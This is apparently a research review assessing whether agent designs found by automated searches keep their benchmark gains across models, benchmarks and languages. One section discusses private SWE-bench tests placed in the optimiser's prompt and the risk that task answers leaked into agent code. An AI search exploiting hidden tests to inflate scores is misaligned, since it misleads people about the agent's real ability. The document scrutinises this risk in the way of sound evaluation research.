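The corresponding test of the Polyglot agent is in the paper's appendix. The gains of 1.3 and 1.2 points are about three tasks each. The standard error of each gain is about 4.4 points if the scores are independent, and about 3 points if using the same tasks reduces it as much as it usually does. Both gains are well below either standard error, so the data are also compatible with a small loss.

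The Polyglot results don't support the conclusion of Zhang and colleagues, who say here, as they do for the SWE-bench agent, that the improvements generalize across models. Most of what the search achieved with o3-mini didn't carry over to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even with the wider margin, the gain with Claude could hardly be more than 10 points, compared with 16.5 points with o3-mini.

One possible reason is that Claude needed the evolved agent less. With the seed agent, both Claude models solved more Polyglot tasks (32.0% and 35.6%) than o3-mini did with the evolved agent (30.7%). Claude may already have run tests and revised its code without a workflow that required it. Overwriting whole files is also a much smaller handicap on Polyglot, where tasks mostly involve a single file.

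Nobody ran a Polyglot search with Claude as the executor, so the share of the gain retained in transfer cannot be calculated. Such a search might also have found little to improve.

### Between SWE-bench and Polyglot

For the benchmark transfer, both native gains are known. The SWE-bench agent on Polyglot gives:

transferred gain = 28.9 − 14.2 = 14.7 points

native gain = 30.7 − 14.2 = 16.5 points

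retained share = 14.7 ÷ 16.5 = 89%

The Polyglot agent on SWE-bench gives:

transferred gain = 24.5 − 20.0 = 4.5 points

native gain = 50.0 − 20.0 = 30.0 points

retained share = 4.5 ÷ 30.0 = 15%

The transferred agent's gain on Polyglot is clearly larger than chance would produce. The native agent scored 1.8 points higher there, a difference of only four tasks, so the two agents may well be equally good on that benchmark. On SWE-bench, the transferred agent's gain of 4.5 points has a margin of error of about 6 to 8 points, so the true gain could be zero. Its shortfall of 25.5 points against the native agent is far too large to be noise.

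Zhang and colleagues call these "truly held-out tests" and take the gains as evidence of general skill rather than overfitting. That is a fair reading of the SWE-bench agent's result, because the search that produced the agent never used a Polyglot task, but the Polyglot agent's result gives this reading little support.

The native gains are probably somewhat overstated. During the Polyglot search, the best agent scored 38.0% on a sample of 50 tasks. On the full benchmark it scored 30.7%, while the seed's score hardly changed (14.0% and 14.2%). Almost a third of the 24-point gain disappeared without any change of model or benchmark. The SWE-bench agent's 50.0% comes from tasks that the search had used for selection, so it could drop in the same way on new tasks. If the true native gain on SWE-bench were 20 points instead of 30, the Polyglot agent would have retained 23% of it, still a small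 share.

### Which model ran the benchmark tests

These two tests changed the model along with the benchmark. In all the main experiments, agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench and o3-mini on Polyglot, so the SWE-bench agent switched to o3-mini and the Polyglot agent to Claude. The seed agent's scores are consistent with this, since it solves 14.2% of Polyglot with o3-mini but 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

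This makes the 89% more impressive, since the agent kept its gain through two changes at once, but it also makes the 15% harder to interpret. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the executor, the Polyglot agent gained only 1.3 points on Polyglot itself, so its poor result on SWE-bench may have as much to do with the new model as with the new benchmark. Running the Polyglot agent on SWE-bench with o3-mini would help separate the two explanations, but the published results don't include such a run.

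The comparison has another flaw. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), who reused the published code in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, point out that the two seeds differ. The Polyglot seed contains test commands for several programming languages, while the SWE-bench seed has functions for finding and running a project's existing tests. Each transferred agent descends from one seed but is compared with the other's score. Some of the measured gain or loss could therefore come from the difference between the seeds rather than from anything the search added.

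### Why the transfer was lopsided

The SWE-bench and Polyglot agents use similar ideas, so the details of their editing tools may better explain why only the SWE-bench agent transferred well. Zhang and colleagues describe two agents from the SWE-bench run that were meant to make finer edits. One kept the whole-file editing command and added options for partial edits, and it scored 23.3%. The other replaced the command with string replacement and scored 40.5%. The Polyglot agent also kept the whole-file command, and its 24.5% on SWE-bench is close to the weaker agent's score. A model that still has the old command may keep using it, which does little harm in Polyglot's short files but a lot in a large project.

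How the agents read test results may also matter. For Python, the Polyglot agent looks for lines in the format of pytest, a common testing tool. Django, the source of three quarters of the SWE-bench tasks, has its own test runner with a different output format. If the agent can't read the results properly, it has little feedback to work from in its second and third attempts. The SWE-bench agent instead uses the functions for existing tests that it inherited from its seed.

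Differences between the tasks favour transfer from SWE-bench to Polyglot. A SWE-bench task can require changes to several files in a large project, so an agent has to find the right place, make small edits and keep track of a long conversation. Most of these abilities also help, or at least do no harm, when the task is to write one file. But they do little to improve results on Polyglot, so a search run on it is less likely to develop them. The Polyglot agent, for example, has no step that summarizes a long conversation.

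None of these explanations has been tested directly. A simple test of the first would be to give the Polyglot agent the SWE-bench agent's edit tool and change nothing else.

### The private tests in the diagnosis prompt

SWE-bench uses private tests, hidden from the agent, to check whether it has solved a task. In the SWE-bench run, however, o1's prompt included the private tests for the failed task and their results, along with an instruction to propose improvements that would work for any project. In principle, the answers to particular tasks could have reached the agent's code this way.

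Zhang and colleagues respond that they inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of memorized solutions. They add that the improvements often carried over to other tasks and models. The published changes to the best SWE-bench agent fit the finding about memorization, because they involve line ranges, retries and summaries, which aren't specific to any one bug.

The second point is only partly convincing. The transfer to Polyglot addresses the concern, since no private test from SWE-bench could help there, but the transfer to other models doesn't, because it used the same 200 tasks and a memorized solution would work with any model. Subtler leakage also remains possible. Private tests show which kinds of mistakes cause failures on SWE-bench, and o1 could have favoured general features that prevent those mistakes. Such features would be useful on similar tasks, but a search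 without access to the tests might not have found them so quickly.

### From Python to other languages

To test transfer between languages, Zhang and colleagues ran the search on only Polyglot's Python tasks and then tested the resulting agent on the other languages. They compared it with the seed, the agent evolved on all languages, and Aider, an open-source coding agent whose developer had tuned it on Polyglot for over a year. On Python tasks, the agent evolved on Python did slightly better than the one evolved on all languages. On the other languages, its performance was somewhat worse but still comparable, and it clearly beat both the seed and Aider.

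The slight advantage on Python means little, because only 34 of the benchmark's 225 tasks are in Python, according to the results by language in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). One Python task is therefore worth about 3 percentage points, and a score around 30% has a standard error of about 8 points. The results on the other languages are more reliable because they cover up to 191 tasks.

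The shift from Python to other languages was also milder than it sounds. The same exercises recur in several languages. For example, the 60 tasks used in the main Polyglot search include "wordy", an exercise in parsing word problems, in Rust, Java, JavaScript and Python. The seed agent already had test commands for the other languages. The standard prompt for Polyglot searches also told o1 that the agent would have to work in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. If the Python-only run used this prompt too, o1 was told about the other languages and had good reason to avoid features that work in just one.

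The result still shows that failures on Python tasks were enough to find improvements that help elsewhere. The code of the main Polyglot agent makes this plausible, because its finer edits and repeated attempts don't depend on the language. Only its test parser is language-specific. It has separate rules for Python, JavaScript and Rust, and uses a simple word count for other languages.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

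A high-scoring agent does not always produce good descendants, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to modify next by the pooled success rate of each agent and all its descendants. It also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing poor ones early.

Wang and colleagues first repeated the Darwin search with newer models and a smaller budget of 800 task attempts. With GPT-5 mini as the executor, the seed solved 40.0% of 60 SWE-bench tasks and the best Darwin agent solved 53.3%. This 13.3-point gain was less than half the original 30, and the Huxley search gained 16.7 points from the same seed. The newer model evidently performed better with the simple seed, which left less room for a search to improve on it.

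For their transfer test, they gave the search a different seed, with only the shell and no edit tool, and allowed five hours per task instead of one. This seed already solved 53.2% of the full SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 mini, and the evolved agent solved 61.4%. They then moved the agent to SWE-bench Lite, another selection of 300 tasks from the same collection. Because 93 of these tasks also appear in SWE-bench Verified, they reported a separate score for the remaining 207:

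| Agent and executor | 207 unseen tasks | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, GPT-5 mini | 34.8 | 44.0 |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | 39.6 | 47.6 |
| Evolved agent, GPT-5 mini | 40.1 | 49.0 |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.3 | 56.7 |
| Evolved agent, GPT-5 | 48.8 | 57.3 |

On the unseen tasks, the evolved agent scored 5.3 points higher than the seed agent, solving 11 more tasks. The margin of error is about 7 points, even assuming that testing both agents on the same tasks reduces it by the usual amount, so the gain is probable but not certain. The evolved agent solved one more task than SWE-agent, a well-known hand-made agent.

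Wang and colleagues conclude from the last row that the design transfers across models. But they don't report the seed's score with GPT-5, which would probably also have been higher. The evolved agent with GPT-5 solved one more unseen task than SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, but the two agents differ in model as well as design.

The test on SWE-Bench-Live, a benchmark of more recent issues, also lacks a score for the seed. The evolved agent, using GPT-5.1 Codex mini, solved 27.0% of a smaller version of the benchmark, while the previous leader had solved 24.7%. This makes it unlikely that the agent depended on tasks in the model's training data.

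### The Mendel Gödel Machine

Liu and colleagues' Mendel Gödel Machine changes the evidence that the optimiser receives. The Darwin and Huxley searches base each modification on one agent's attempt at one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also compare one agent's attempts at two tasks to find a shared weakness, or two agents' attempts at the same task so that the one that failed can adopt what the other did right. During the search, the agents had no access to private tests or their results.

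In their experiments, the Huxley and Mendel searches started from the same seed and had the same budget of 200 task attempts and 24 modifications. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, was the executor. They then tested the frozen agents in two ways. The agents from Polyglot moved to SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks in larger projects, and to SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages, among them PHP and Ruby, which Polyglot lacks. The agents from SWE-bench Verified kept their tasks but ran with two DeepSeek models:

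| Search on | Test | Seed | Huxley agent | Mendel agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | Polyglot, Qwen3.6 (native) | 50.8 | 77.9 | 93.2 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro, Qwen3.6 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench Multilingual, Qwen3.6 | 41.7 | 43.3 | 55.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Same tasks, Qwen3.6 (native) | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Same tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0 | 60.0 | 66.7 |
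| SWE-bench Verified | Same tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0 | 70.0 | 75.0 |

The Huxley agent gained 27.1 points on Polyglot but showed no average gain on the two new benchmarks, solving two fewer tasks than the seed on one and one more on the other. The Darwin agent also transferred weakly from Polyglot to SWE-bench, but the Huxley agent was tested with the same executor throughout. Polyglot may therefore be a poor benchmark for evolving agents that work in large projects, whatever the model.

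The Mendel agent did better, gaining 10.0 and 13.3 points, or 6 and 8 tasks, on tests of 60 tasks each. The gain on SWE-bench Pro alone could be chance. The combined gain is 11.7 points, with a margin of error of about 9 to 12 points, so some of the improvement probably carried over. Nobody ran a search on either target, so the share of a direct search's gain that the agent retained is unknown. Its gains are much smaller than the 42.4 points on Polyglot but similar to the 10.0 points that the Mendel search gained on SWE-bench Verified.

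Liu and colleagues attribute the better transfer to their additional comparisons, which they think lead to general improvements in the workflow. Comparing one agent from each search can't establish this, and they acknowledge that cost limited how many times they could repeat the searches.

The agents gained more when moved to another model than they had in the original search, as the Darwin agent did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the Huxley agent gained 25 points and the Mendel agent 30, both well outside the margin of error. The Mendel agent led the Huxley agent by only three or four tasks with each model, too few to show that its design transfers better.

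The seed's low scores explain part of these gains. Qwen3.6 solved 68.3% of the tasks with the seed, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved only 45.0%. But Qwen3.6 could reason at length before each answer, and the DeepSeek models ran with this mode switched off. An evolved workflow in which the model plans, tests and revises may partly replace the missing reasoning. If so, the gain could be much smaller with DeepSeek's reasoning switched on.

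In a final test, Liu and colleagues ran the Mendel agent from Polyglot with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on all 225 Polyglot tasks. It solved 96.9%, compared with 93.3% with Qwen3.6. The agent works well with the new model, but they again give no score for the seed.

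## When does a gain survive a change of base model?

Most frozen model swaps published in 2026 show a gain, often between 3 and 10 points. Several tested the new model on the same tasks used in the search, so knowledge of those tasks may explain part of the gain. In the broadest test on unseen tasks, which moved ten designs to two new models, the average gain was close to zero. Weaker models don't reliably gain more than stronger ones, and time limits fitted to the source model can distort the comparison.

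### How the searches worked

Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), the search by Lin and colleagues that keeps a single line of descent and checks its predictions about each edit, used GPT-5.4 in three roles, always at the "high" reasoning setting. As the executor, GPT-5.4 attempted all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 at least twice per round. As an analyst, it read the logs and wrote a report on the failures and successes in each task. As the optimiser, it edited the design's files, but it could not change the tests, the model or the reasoning budget. After ten rounds and about 32 hours, the best design solved 77.0% of the tasks, compared with 69.7% for the seed. Lin and colleagues then froze this design and ran it on the same 89 tasks with three models from other companies and with GPT-5.4 at two other reasoning settings.

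Meta-Harness gives the optimiser more freedom by letting a coding agent read the code, scores and logs of earlier designs and rewrite any part of the program. Each candidate then runs on the whole set of search tasks. In the original experiments, one of its designs for olympiad-level mathematics raised accuracy on 200 problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models not used in the search.

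VERSE adds testing tools to an existing optimiser. Before submitting an edit, the optimiser can run it on up to three training tasks, replay a recorded failure, or remove one step from a failed attempt to see whether the failure disappears. In some versions, the optimiser also revises its own prompts, tools and notes between rounds. *VERSE* describes six-round searches on SWE-rebench, with 110 tasks for training, 50 for choosing the best design and 108 newer ones for the final test. For the model swap, ten searches used a small model as the executor. Four reimplemented Meta-Harness, AHE and two other methods, Self-Harness and HarnessX. Another four added VERSE's tools to these methods, and in the last two the optimiser could also revise itself.

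The other experiments differ mainly in how they separate the search from the test. *HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) evolved a design on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and kept the other 450 for testing. Its search rejects any edit that names a particular task or test. *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used GAIA2, where the agent acts as an assistant on a simulated smartphone. It searched with one set of fictional phone owners and tested with another.

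*MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set aside 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks for the test. Before each test task, a controller looks up similar cases in the search record and adjusts the design, without any feedback from the test, so the design is not completely frozen. *Harness²* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) went further and built a separate design for each task.

In the table, "seen" means the search had already used the test tasks. Scores are percentages of tasks solved, except on WorkBuddy-Bench, a benchmark of coding and office work, where a task's score is the share of its checks that pass.

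| Search | Source model | Target model | Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Terminal-Bench 2 | 89, seen | 51.7 | 61.8 |
| AHE | GPT-5.4 | Qwen-3.6-Plus | Terminal-Bench 2 | 89, seen | 56.2 | 62.5 |
| AHE | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 | 89, seen | 36.5 | 41.6 |
| Harness² | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GLM-5 | WorkBuddy-Bench, code | 40, seen | 58.5 | 75.8 |
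| HarnessCompass | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | SWE-bench Verified | 450, new | 70.2 | 73.6 |
| AutoSaddler | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GAIA2 | 300, new | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| MemoHarness | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Terminal-Bench | 18, new | 53.0 | 58.3 |
| MemoHarness | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Terminal-Bench | 18, new | 61.1 | 69.4 |
| MemoHarness | GPT-5.3-Codex | Qwen3.5-397B | Terminal-Bench | 18, new | 44.4 | 52.8 |
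| MemoHarness | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Terminal-Bench | 18, new | 50.0 | 73.3 |
| MemoHarness | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-4.1 | Terminal-Bench | 18, new | 50.0 | 53.8 |
| MemoHarness | GPT-5.3-Codex | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Terminal-Bench | 18, new | 33.3 | 44.4 |
| Ten designs in VERSE | a small model | Qwen3-Coder-480B | SWE-rebench | 108, new | 13.9 | 12.0 to 21.0 |
| Ten designs in VERSE | a small model | DeepSeek V3.2 | SWE-rebench | 108, new | 28.1 | 24.4 to 29.0 |

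The starting designs differ in quality. AHE and HarnessCompass started from an agent with only a shell. AutoSaddler started from GAIA2's standard agent and Harness² from OpenCode, so the gains of these two are improvements on agents that people already use. With GPT-5.4, AHE's design also beat Codex, OpenAI's hand-made coding agent, by 5.1 points. Lin and colleagues did not run Codex with the other models, so a good hand-made agent might have matched AHE's design with those models.

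### New models on old tasks

AHE's design gained 10.1 points on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, or nine of the 89 tasks. That is just inside the 95% margin of error, and the gains on Qwen (6.3 points) and Gemini (5.1 points) are well inside it. On GPT-5.4, the design gained 2.3 points, or about two tasks, at each of the two other reasoning settings. Five positive results would be unlikely if the design had no effect, but they all come from the same tasks, so they are weaker evidence than five independent tests would be.

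These tasks had also shaped the design over ten rounds. Its long-term memory contains 12 lessons from them, and some, such as one about cancelling queued jobs, seem specific to a single task.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues ran AHE on their 50 search tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where it raised GPT-5.4's score by 9.0 points. On the other 450 tasks, the same design gained only 3.1 points with the same model. If AHE's results on Terminal-Bench depend as heavily on the search tasks, much of the gain with other models would disappear on new tasks.

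Their own design did better on the 450 unseen tasks, gaining 8.8 points for GPT-5.4. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gain fell to 3.4 points, slightly less than the margin of error of about 4 points. Sonnet had fewer failures left to fix, but this explains only part of the drop, since the gain equals 18% of the tasks that GPT-5.4 failed with the seed and only 11% of those that Sonnet failed.

Both models ran with reasoning switched off. With GPT-5.4, the seed solved 51.8% of the 500 tasks. Lin and colleagues' seed, also limited to a shell, solved 75.2% of the same benchmark with GPT-5.4 at high reasoning. This 23-point difference is more than twice the gain from HarnessCompass. As in the Mendel Gödel Machine's test with DeepSeek, the evolved design may have partly made up for the missing reasoning.

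Knowledge of the tasks matters most in Harness², which instructs its optimiser to treat verified facts about the task's files as the most valuable thing to write into a design. For example, if two files use different names for the same job, the design should state which names match rather than explain how to find the match. A model that uses such a design has less of the task left to work out.

Claude Opus 4.8, the optimiser, wrote the designs after seeing Gemini 3.5 Flash attempt the tasks. With these designs, GLM-5 gained 17.3 points on code. Opus 4.8 itself gained only 2.6 points on code and 1.1 on office work, and Gemini 3.7 Flash gained 0.3 on code and 6.4 on office work. GLM-5 probably benefited from facts that a stronger model had worked out, while Opus 4.8 could work out many of them again on its own. Such designs are useful for anyone who wants a cheap model to repeat known tasks,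 but these results are little evidence of how the designs would do on new ones.

### Ten designs with an average gain near zero

The VERSE experiment changed the model and used tasks that none of the searches had used. With DeepSeek V3.2, the ten designs solved 26.5% of the tasks on average, compared with 28.1% for the seed, and only two beat the seed. With Qwen3-Coder-480B, most designs stayed within 2.5 points of the seed, but the design from HarnessX with VERSE's tools gained 7.1 points. It contains an editing tool that let Qwen avoid a recurring error in its shell commands.

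*VERSE* also reports the same swap for ten designs evolved on Terminal-Bench. Most again stayed near the seed, and with Qwen they lost 1.8 points on average. None had a gain like the one from the editing tool, because the executor in that experiment never had to pass edits through the shell in the same way.

The searches in VERSE had found little that could carry over, which may explain why this result seems to contradict those of Lin and colleagues. The small model solved 28.7% of the SWE-rebench test tasks with the seed and 29.3% with AHE's design, so there was almost no gain to transfer. With VERSE's tools added, AHE's design reached 32.7%. On DeepSeek V3.2, this better design scored 27.2%, about a point below the seed, so a gain of 4 points did disappear. However, with 108 tasks, changes of this size could be due to chance.

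AHE and VERSE also differ in the quality of the optimiser. GPT-5.4 wrote AHE's original design, while the searches in VERSE used small and mid-size models. The near-zero average in VERSE is therefore weak evidence against the transfer of a strong design. It is better evidence about what to expect from an ordinary search result, which may have been almost useless on new tasks even before anyone changed the model.

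### Optimisers under equal conditions

Park and colleagues compared three optimisers on the same model and tasks. AutoSaddler works through small batches of tasks and investigates the failures in detail. It then makes a limited change to the prompts, tools or control code, and records what each change fixed or broke. It tests promising changes on separate development tasks. GEPA rewrites only the system prompt, while Meta-Harness can rewrite all of the agent's code.

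They also ran AutoSaddler with one of its features removed at a time. Claude Opus 4.6 executed the tasks in all searches, and Claude Haiku 4.5 then ran the finished designs. The gains are relative to the standard agent, which solved 53.0% of the test tasks with Opus and 30.0% with Haiku:

| Design from | Gain with Opus 4.6 (source) | Gain with Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSaddler | +9.0 | +5.6 |
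| AutoSaddler without detailed diagnosis | +4.8 | −0.8 |
| AutoSaddler without limits on the type of edit | +3.9 | +2.0 |
| GEPA | +1.6 | +1.4 |
| Meta-Harness | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| AutoSaddler without the record and development tasks | −2.4 | −3.1 |

With Haiku, AutoSaddler's design scored 35.6%, GEPA's 31.4% and Meta-Harness's 30.2%, but the three designs had already differed in the same way with Opus. GEPA and Meta-Harness had gained almost nothing with Opus, so they lost very little in the change to Haiku. AutoSaddler therefore found more improvements that could transfer, but they were not necessarily more portable.

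Among the six designs, those that gained more with Opus usually also gained more with Haiku. Since the test tasks were new in both cases, a gain on unseen tasks with the source model seems useful for predicting a gain with another model. It is not fully reliable, however, because the version without detailed diagnosis had the second-largest gain with Opus and none with Haiku. Only AutoSaddler's gain of 5.6 points exceeds the margin of error, which is about 5 points for 300 tasks.

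The conditions were equal in most respects, but Park and colleagues developed AutoSaddler and had to adapt its competitors to GAIA2. They gave Meta-Harness about 2,800 task attempts, compared with about 1,000 for AutoSaddler, and added the development tasks to its training tasks because it has no separate step for choosing a design that generalizes. A second search with each optimiser gave similar scores on the largest group of test tasks, so Meta-Harness's poor result is probably not due to an unlucky search. The benchmark may be part of the reason, because in the main experiment of VERSE, which used a different executor, Meta-Harness gained about 5 points on unseen SWE-rebench tasks and was the best of the four original methods.

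### Do weaker models gain more?

Lin and colleagues think that models with more room for improvement rely more on the coordination built into a design, while stronger models can organize their work without it. GLM-5's large gain in Harness² and Opus 4.8's small gains fit this idea. But *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) reports that mid-level models gain the most and weak ones fail to use the design.

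AHE's own results look more like this second pattern. The last column divides the gain by the share of tasks that the model failed with the seed:

| Executor | Seed | Gain | Gain as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 36.5 | +5.1 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.7 | +10.1 | 21% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 56.2 | +6.3 | 14% |
| GPT-5.4, high (source) | 69.7 | +7.3 | 24% |

Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite was the weakest model and had the most failures to fix, but it gained the least of the three new models. In AutoSaddler's test, Haiku also gained less than Opus, although with the standard agent Haiku failed 70% of the tasks and Opus only 47%. In the older tests of Meta Agent Search, Claude 3 Haiku gained less than the stronger GPT-4o.

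A simple calculation shows how such a peak in the middle could arise. In the formula from *TransHarness*, the gain is (1 − p₀)r − p₀q. A weak model has a low success rate p₀ and therefore many failures, but it may not be able to follow the new design, so the share r of failures that the design fixes stays low. Suppose that r grows in proportion to p₀, so that r = c·p₀ for some constant c, and that the design breaks no successes (q = 0). Then:

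gain = c·p₀(1 − p₀)

The calculated gain is largest when the model solves half the tasks, and it shrinks towards zero as the model approaches solving none or all of them. The real relation between r and p₀ is unknown, so the position of the peak means little. But the calculation explains why experiments can disagree about which models gain more. An experiment with only mid-level and strong models would suggest that weaker models gain more, while one with only weak and mid-level models would suggest that stronger models do.

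MemoHarness tests the most target models, but its gains show no clear pattern. GLM-5 and GPT-4.1 both started at 50.0%, yet GLM-5 gained 23.3 points and GPT-4.1 only 3.8. Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 gained little because stronger models leave less room for improvement, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini-3.1-Pro started higher and gained more.

With 18 test tasks, one task is worth 5.6 points and the margin of error for a gain is about 23 points. GLM-5's gain is at the edge of this margin and the others are well within it. The reported mean gain of 9.8 points includes the source model, and the mean for the six new models alone is 10.0 points. The consistent direction of the gains suggests that the design helps, but the data are too imprecise to rank the models by gain.

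Small tests also make weaker models falsely appear to gain more. If a model has bad luck in the run with the old design, its starting score is too low and its gain is too high by the same amount. Among several equally good models, the one with the worst luck at the start will therefore seem both the weakest and the most improved. Measuring each model's ability separately, on other tasks or in other runs, would avoid this.

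The VERSE experiment suggests that whether a gain survives a change of model may depend more on the model's particular mistakes than on its general strength. Qwen3-Coder-480B gained from one design because the design prevented an error the model often made on SWE-rebench. On Terminal-Bench, where this error could not occur, the model gained nothing on average.

### Time and step limits fitted to one model

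An agent usually has a fixed amount of time or number of steps for each task. The optimiser tests designs within these limits using only the source model, so it may add checks that this model has time to run. A slower model using the same design may then run out of time.

For example, suppose a task has a one-hour limit and the evolved design adds ten checking steps at the end. A model that takes 40 minutes with the seed and one minute per step finishes in 50 minutes. A slower model that takes 45 minutes with the seed and two minutes per step would need 65, so the attempt counts as a failure even if the solution was ready before the checks began. These numbers are invented, but AHE's time limit was one hour, and its design does require a check before the agent may finish.

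A time limit can also inflate the measured gain. If the evolved design works faster than the seed, a slow model may time out less often with it. The gain is then real for a user with the same time limit, but it would shrink for someone who can let the seed finish.

Some designs include step limits that may not suit a new base model. The design that worked well with Qwen in VERSE sends reminders if the agent has not edited a file or run the tests after a fixed number of steps. These reminders could come too early for a model that reads more code before its first edit.

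Lin and colleagues found that their design gained 7.3 points with GPT-5.4 at the high reasoning setting, but only 2.3 at both the lower ("medium") and the higher ("xhigh") setting. They attribute the smaller gain at xhigh to time-outs and the smaller gain at medium, where the model had time to spare, to weaker reasoning.

The time limit is a plausible cause at xhigh, but the comparison also favours the high setting. The 77.0% score comes from the best of ten rounds, chosen by its results on these 89 tasks with GPT-5.4 at that setting, so luck probably raised it somewhat. The runs at medium and xhigh did not have this advantage. The 5-point difference is also only four or five tasks, so chance alone could produce it.

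Researchers could separate these explanations by counting time-outs for both designs and repeating the swap with a longer time limit. If the gain at xhigh then rose, the original limit would have been lowering the measured gain. Lin and colleagues propose repeating the whole search under several settings, which would take more compute.

### Comparison with designs evolved on the target model

Few of these experiments include a search on the target model, which is necessary to calculate the retained share. Harness² allows it for GLM-5 on code, because Xu and colleagues also refined designs with GLM-5 as the executor. Those designs scored 77.1% after a single round of refinement:

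transferred gain = 75.8 − 58.5 = 17.3 points

native gain = 77.1 − 58.5 = 18.6 points

retained share = 17.3 ÷ 18.6 = 93%

When the optimiser tried five times as many changes for each task, the native score rose to 81.9% and the retained share fell to 74%. Both figures are high, but the designs were again tested on the tasks used to develop them, and Claude Opus 4.8 had written both the native and the transferred designs. The two sets of designs may therefore share facts about the tasks more than a way of working that suits both models.

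The evidence from unseen tasks is harder to interpret. In *VERSE*, two optimisers started again from the seed and searched for two rounds with each new model. With Qwen3-Coder-480B, their designs scored 17.9% and 12.7%, while the best of the ten transferred designs scored 21.0% without further search. Its retained share would be 177% of the better native gain, but this compares the luckiest of ten designs with a very short search. With DeepSeek V3.2, both native designs scored lower than the seed (24.4% and 23.2%, against 28.1%), so the native gain is negative and a retained share has no useful meaning. Where transferred designs failed to beat the seed on this model, a short search on the model itself had also failed to do so.

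Resuming the search from a transferred design worked somewhat better than restarting from the seed. After two rounds, the ten resumed searches averaged 17.4% with Qwen and 26.6% with DeepSeek, compared with 15.3% and 23.8% for the two restarted searches. *VERSE* therefore suggests evolving a design once and adapting it briefly to each new model. Individual scores varied too erratically between rounds for a fixed number of rounds to be reliable. With DeepSeek, the HarnessX design rose from 24.7% to 33.3% after one round and then fell to 31.2%. With Qwen, AHE's design rose from 12.0% to 18.5% and then fell to 9.9%, below its starting score. Anyone who adapts a design this way needs a separate set of tasks to decide which version to keep, and the unchanged seed should be among the candidates.

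## When does a gain survive a change of programming language, benchmark or domain?

Gains survive a change of programming language better than a change of benchmark. Designs evolved for one language usually helped in others, though often less than a design evolved for the target language. Designs moved between software repository tasks and command-line tasks mostly produced gains too small to distinguish from chance, and in one experiment all ten scored lower than the seed design. In text classification, evolved designs led on some new datasets and fell behind on others, in one case because of a rule that suited only the source tasks.

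### From Python to newer tasks in other languages

The main experiment in *VERSE* used the same four search methods as its model-swap experiments, but with a stronger executor, Qwen3.8-27B. Every search used only Python tasks. The finished designs then ran on 108 unseen Python tasks and 107 more recent unseen tasks, 87 of which are in Go, Java, Rust or TypeScript. Each table cell gives a design's gain over the seed in percentage points, first on the Python tasks and then on the newer ones. The seed solved 34.0% of the Python tasks and 27.4% of the newer ones.

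| Search method | Original | With VERSE's testing tools | With the tools and a self-revising optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +5.2 / +1.2 | +0.6 / +0.9 | +8.3 / +10.3 |
| AHE | 0.0 / −1.2 | +4.0 / +8.1 | +1.2 / +2.8 |
| Self-Harness | −4.3 / +1.9 | +6.2 / +4.4 | +0.9 / +2.8 |
| HarnessX | kept the seed | +4.9 / −0.3 | +1.9 / +10.3 |

Meta-Harness had the largest gain of the original methods on the Python tasks, but most of that gain seems to disappear on the newer tasks. In the published scores, the loss came from the 20 newer Python tasks, where the totals imply that the Meta-Harness design succeeded in 15 of 60 attempts and the seed in 22. On the 87 tasks in other languages, the design solved 29.5% and the seed about 25.3%, a gain of 4.2 points.

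With about 107 tasks, a gain has to be around 8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the gains of 5.2 and 1.2 points are compatible with each other and with zero. The design from Meta-Harness's last round, which the search did not select, showed the opposite pattern, gaining less on the Python tasks (1.9 points) than on the newer ones (3.4 points).

Two designs each solved 37.7% of the newer tasks, 10.3 points more than the seed. One came from Meta-Harness and the other from HarnessX, both with VERSE's tools and an optimiser that could revise itself. Their gains exceed the margin of error, although luck probably raised them a little, since they are the best of about a dozen results. The HarnessX design had gained only 1.9 points on the Python test, so that test would have been a poor guide to its gain on the newer tasks.

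*VERSE* also reports results by language for the four designs in the last column. They solved more tasks than designs found by the same search method without VERSE in 16 of the 20 combinations of method and language. The average improvement was 10.3 points in Go and in Java, 4.9 in TypeScript, 4.2 in Python and 2.3 in Rust. The four new languages average about 22 tasks each, so one task changes a score by 4 or 5 points and the order of the languages means little. But all four designs also beat the seed outside Python, by 3.4 to 12.6 points.

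The reimplemented AHE scored the same as the seed on the Python tasks and slightly lower on the newer ones. Because there was no gain on the Python tasks, this did not test whether AHE's gains transfer. The reimplementation was also only a partial repeat of the original AHE, since it kept AHE's way of summarizing failures but used the same models, editing options and rule for selecting a design as the other methods. When VERSE's tools were added to this version, the search found a design that gained 4.0 points on the Python tasks and 8.1 on the newer ones.

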